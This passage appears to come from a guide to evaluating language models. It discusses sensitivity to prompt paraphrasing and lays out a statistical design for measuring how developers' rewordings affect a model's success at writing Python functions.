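Robustness depends on task difficulty, and Paul and colleagues also found that it was lower on more complex programming tasks. If a model succeeds on 99% of realistic requests in varied wordings, a separate sensitivity score adds little for most users. Below that level, sensitivity is still worth measuring. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 to 2026 as agents, with five paraphrases of each task. Most coped well with simulated tool failures, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially. The study scored robustness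 to paraphrasing as the ratio of accuracy on paraphrases to accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, so even a model that is completely insensitive to wording would score slightly below 1 on average.

### A design for a code-generation study

Suppose a software company wants to know whether its developers' phrasing affects how well a model writes Python functions. No attacker is involved, and the developers send many different requests, so the main measure should be an average. One reasonable design is this:

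| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | On average, complete rewordings of the kind developers write lower the model's success rate by less than 5 percentage points |
| Tasks | 200 new Python functions, written after the model's training data ends |
| Criterion | The program passes all the tests for its task |
| Distribution | 30 rewordings per task, drawn separately for each task, with styles in the proportions found in the company's logs |
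| Runs | 2 per rewording and 30 of the original prompt, at the settings developers use |
| Primary measure | The drop in pass@1, averaged over tasks, with a 95% interval |
| Secondary measures | Both success rates, the variance due to wording, the share of tasks with 30 passes out of 30, and the share of unreadable responses |

New tasks reduce the risk that the model has memorized the original descriptions, which would inflate the measured drop in performance. The researchers draw a style, such as terse, chatty or full of typos, and have a language model rewrite the description in that style. They generate each rewording in a separate call and leave any code in the prompt unchanged. They test incomplete descriptions in a separate study.

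Next, programmers who haven't seen the originals write functions from a random sample of the rewordings, and the researchers run the tests on these functions. The results give a rough limit on how much faulty rewordings can inflate the average drop. If 2% of the rewordings change the task, the limit is 2 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, that is a serious error, so the researchers should correct or remove the kinds of rewording that cause it before they test the model.

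The design takes 90 runs per task, or 18,000 in total. Suppose the model passes about 70% of the time, the true drops vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and success rates vary between wordings of the same task with a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error for the average drop is then about ±2.0 points. The company can accept the claim if the measured average drop plus its margin of error is below 5 points.

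When fewer runs are possible, it is better to reduce the number of runs per task than the number of tasks. Under the same assumptions, 2,000 runs spread over 200 tasks, with five rewordings and five runs of the original for each, give a margin of about ±4.3 points. Spreading them over 50 tasks, with 20 of each, gives about ±5.0. Both designs run each rewording only once, however, so they can't measure the variance due to wording.

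The second run of each rewording makes that measurement possible. Within a task, the researchers compare how often two runs of the same rewording both pass with how often runs of two different rewordings both pass. If $p_w$ is the probability of success with wording $w$, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_w^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[p_w]\big)^2 = \text{Var}(p_w),$$

which is the variance due to wording, without the run-to-run noise. For example, if one wording in five always fails and the rest always pass, two runs of the same wording both pass 80% of the time. Two independently drawn wordings both pass 64% of the time, and the difference is 0.16.

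The count of tasks with 30 passes out of 30 uses only the first run of each rewording, so that 30 runs of the original wording are a fair control. A perfect record supports the claim that the model will succeed on at least 90% of similar requests for that task. The report should call this count the "worst of 30 random wordings".

Suppose the model passes 84.0% of the time with the original prompts and 81.6% with the rewordings. The drop is 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.4, so wording has a real effect, but it is within the tolerance. Suppose also that the model passes 52% of tasks under every rewording, and 58% in all 30 runs of the original prompt. Most of the tasks with a failure would then have had one without any rewording. The company could conclude that its developers don't need training in how to phrase requests, but not that the model is safe from attackers or that any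 particular function will work however someone asks for it.

The researchers should set the tolerance and the primary measure before the first run and publish them with the results. They should also publish every prompt, the proportion of each style, the exact model version and settings, the tests, and the verdict from each run. Readers with a different purpose can then use the verdicts to calculate a different measure. The report should include the formulas because names can mislead. *Evalita-LLM*, for example, uses "minimum performance" to mean the lowest score that any model gets with a given prompt, but most readers would expect it to mean the lowest score that a given model gets with any prompt.
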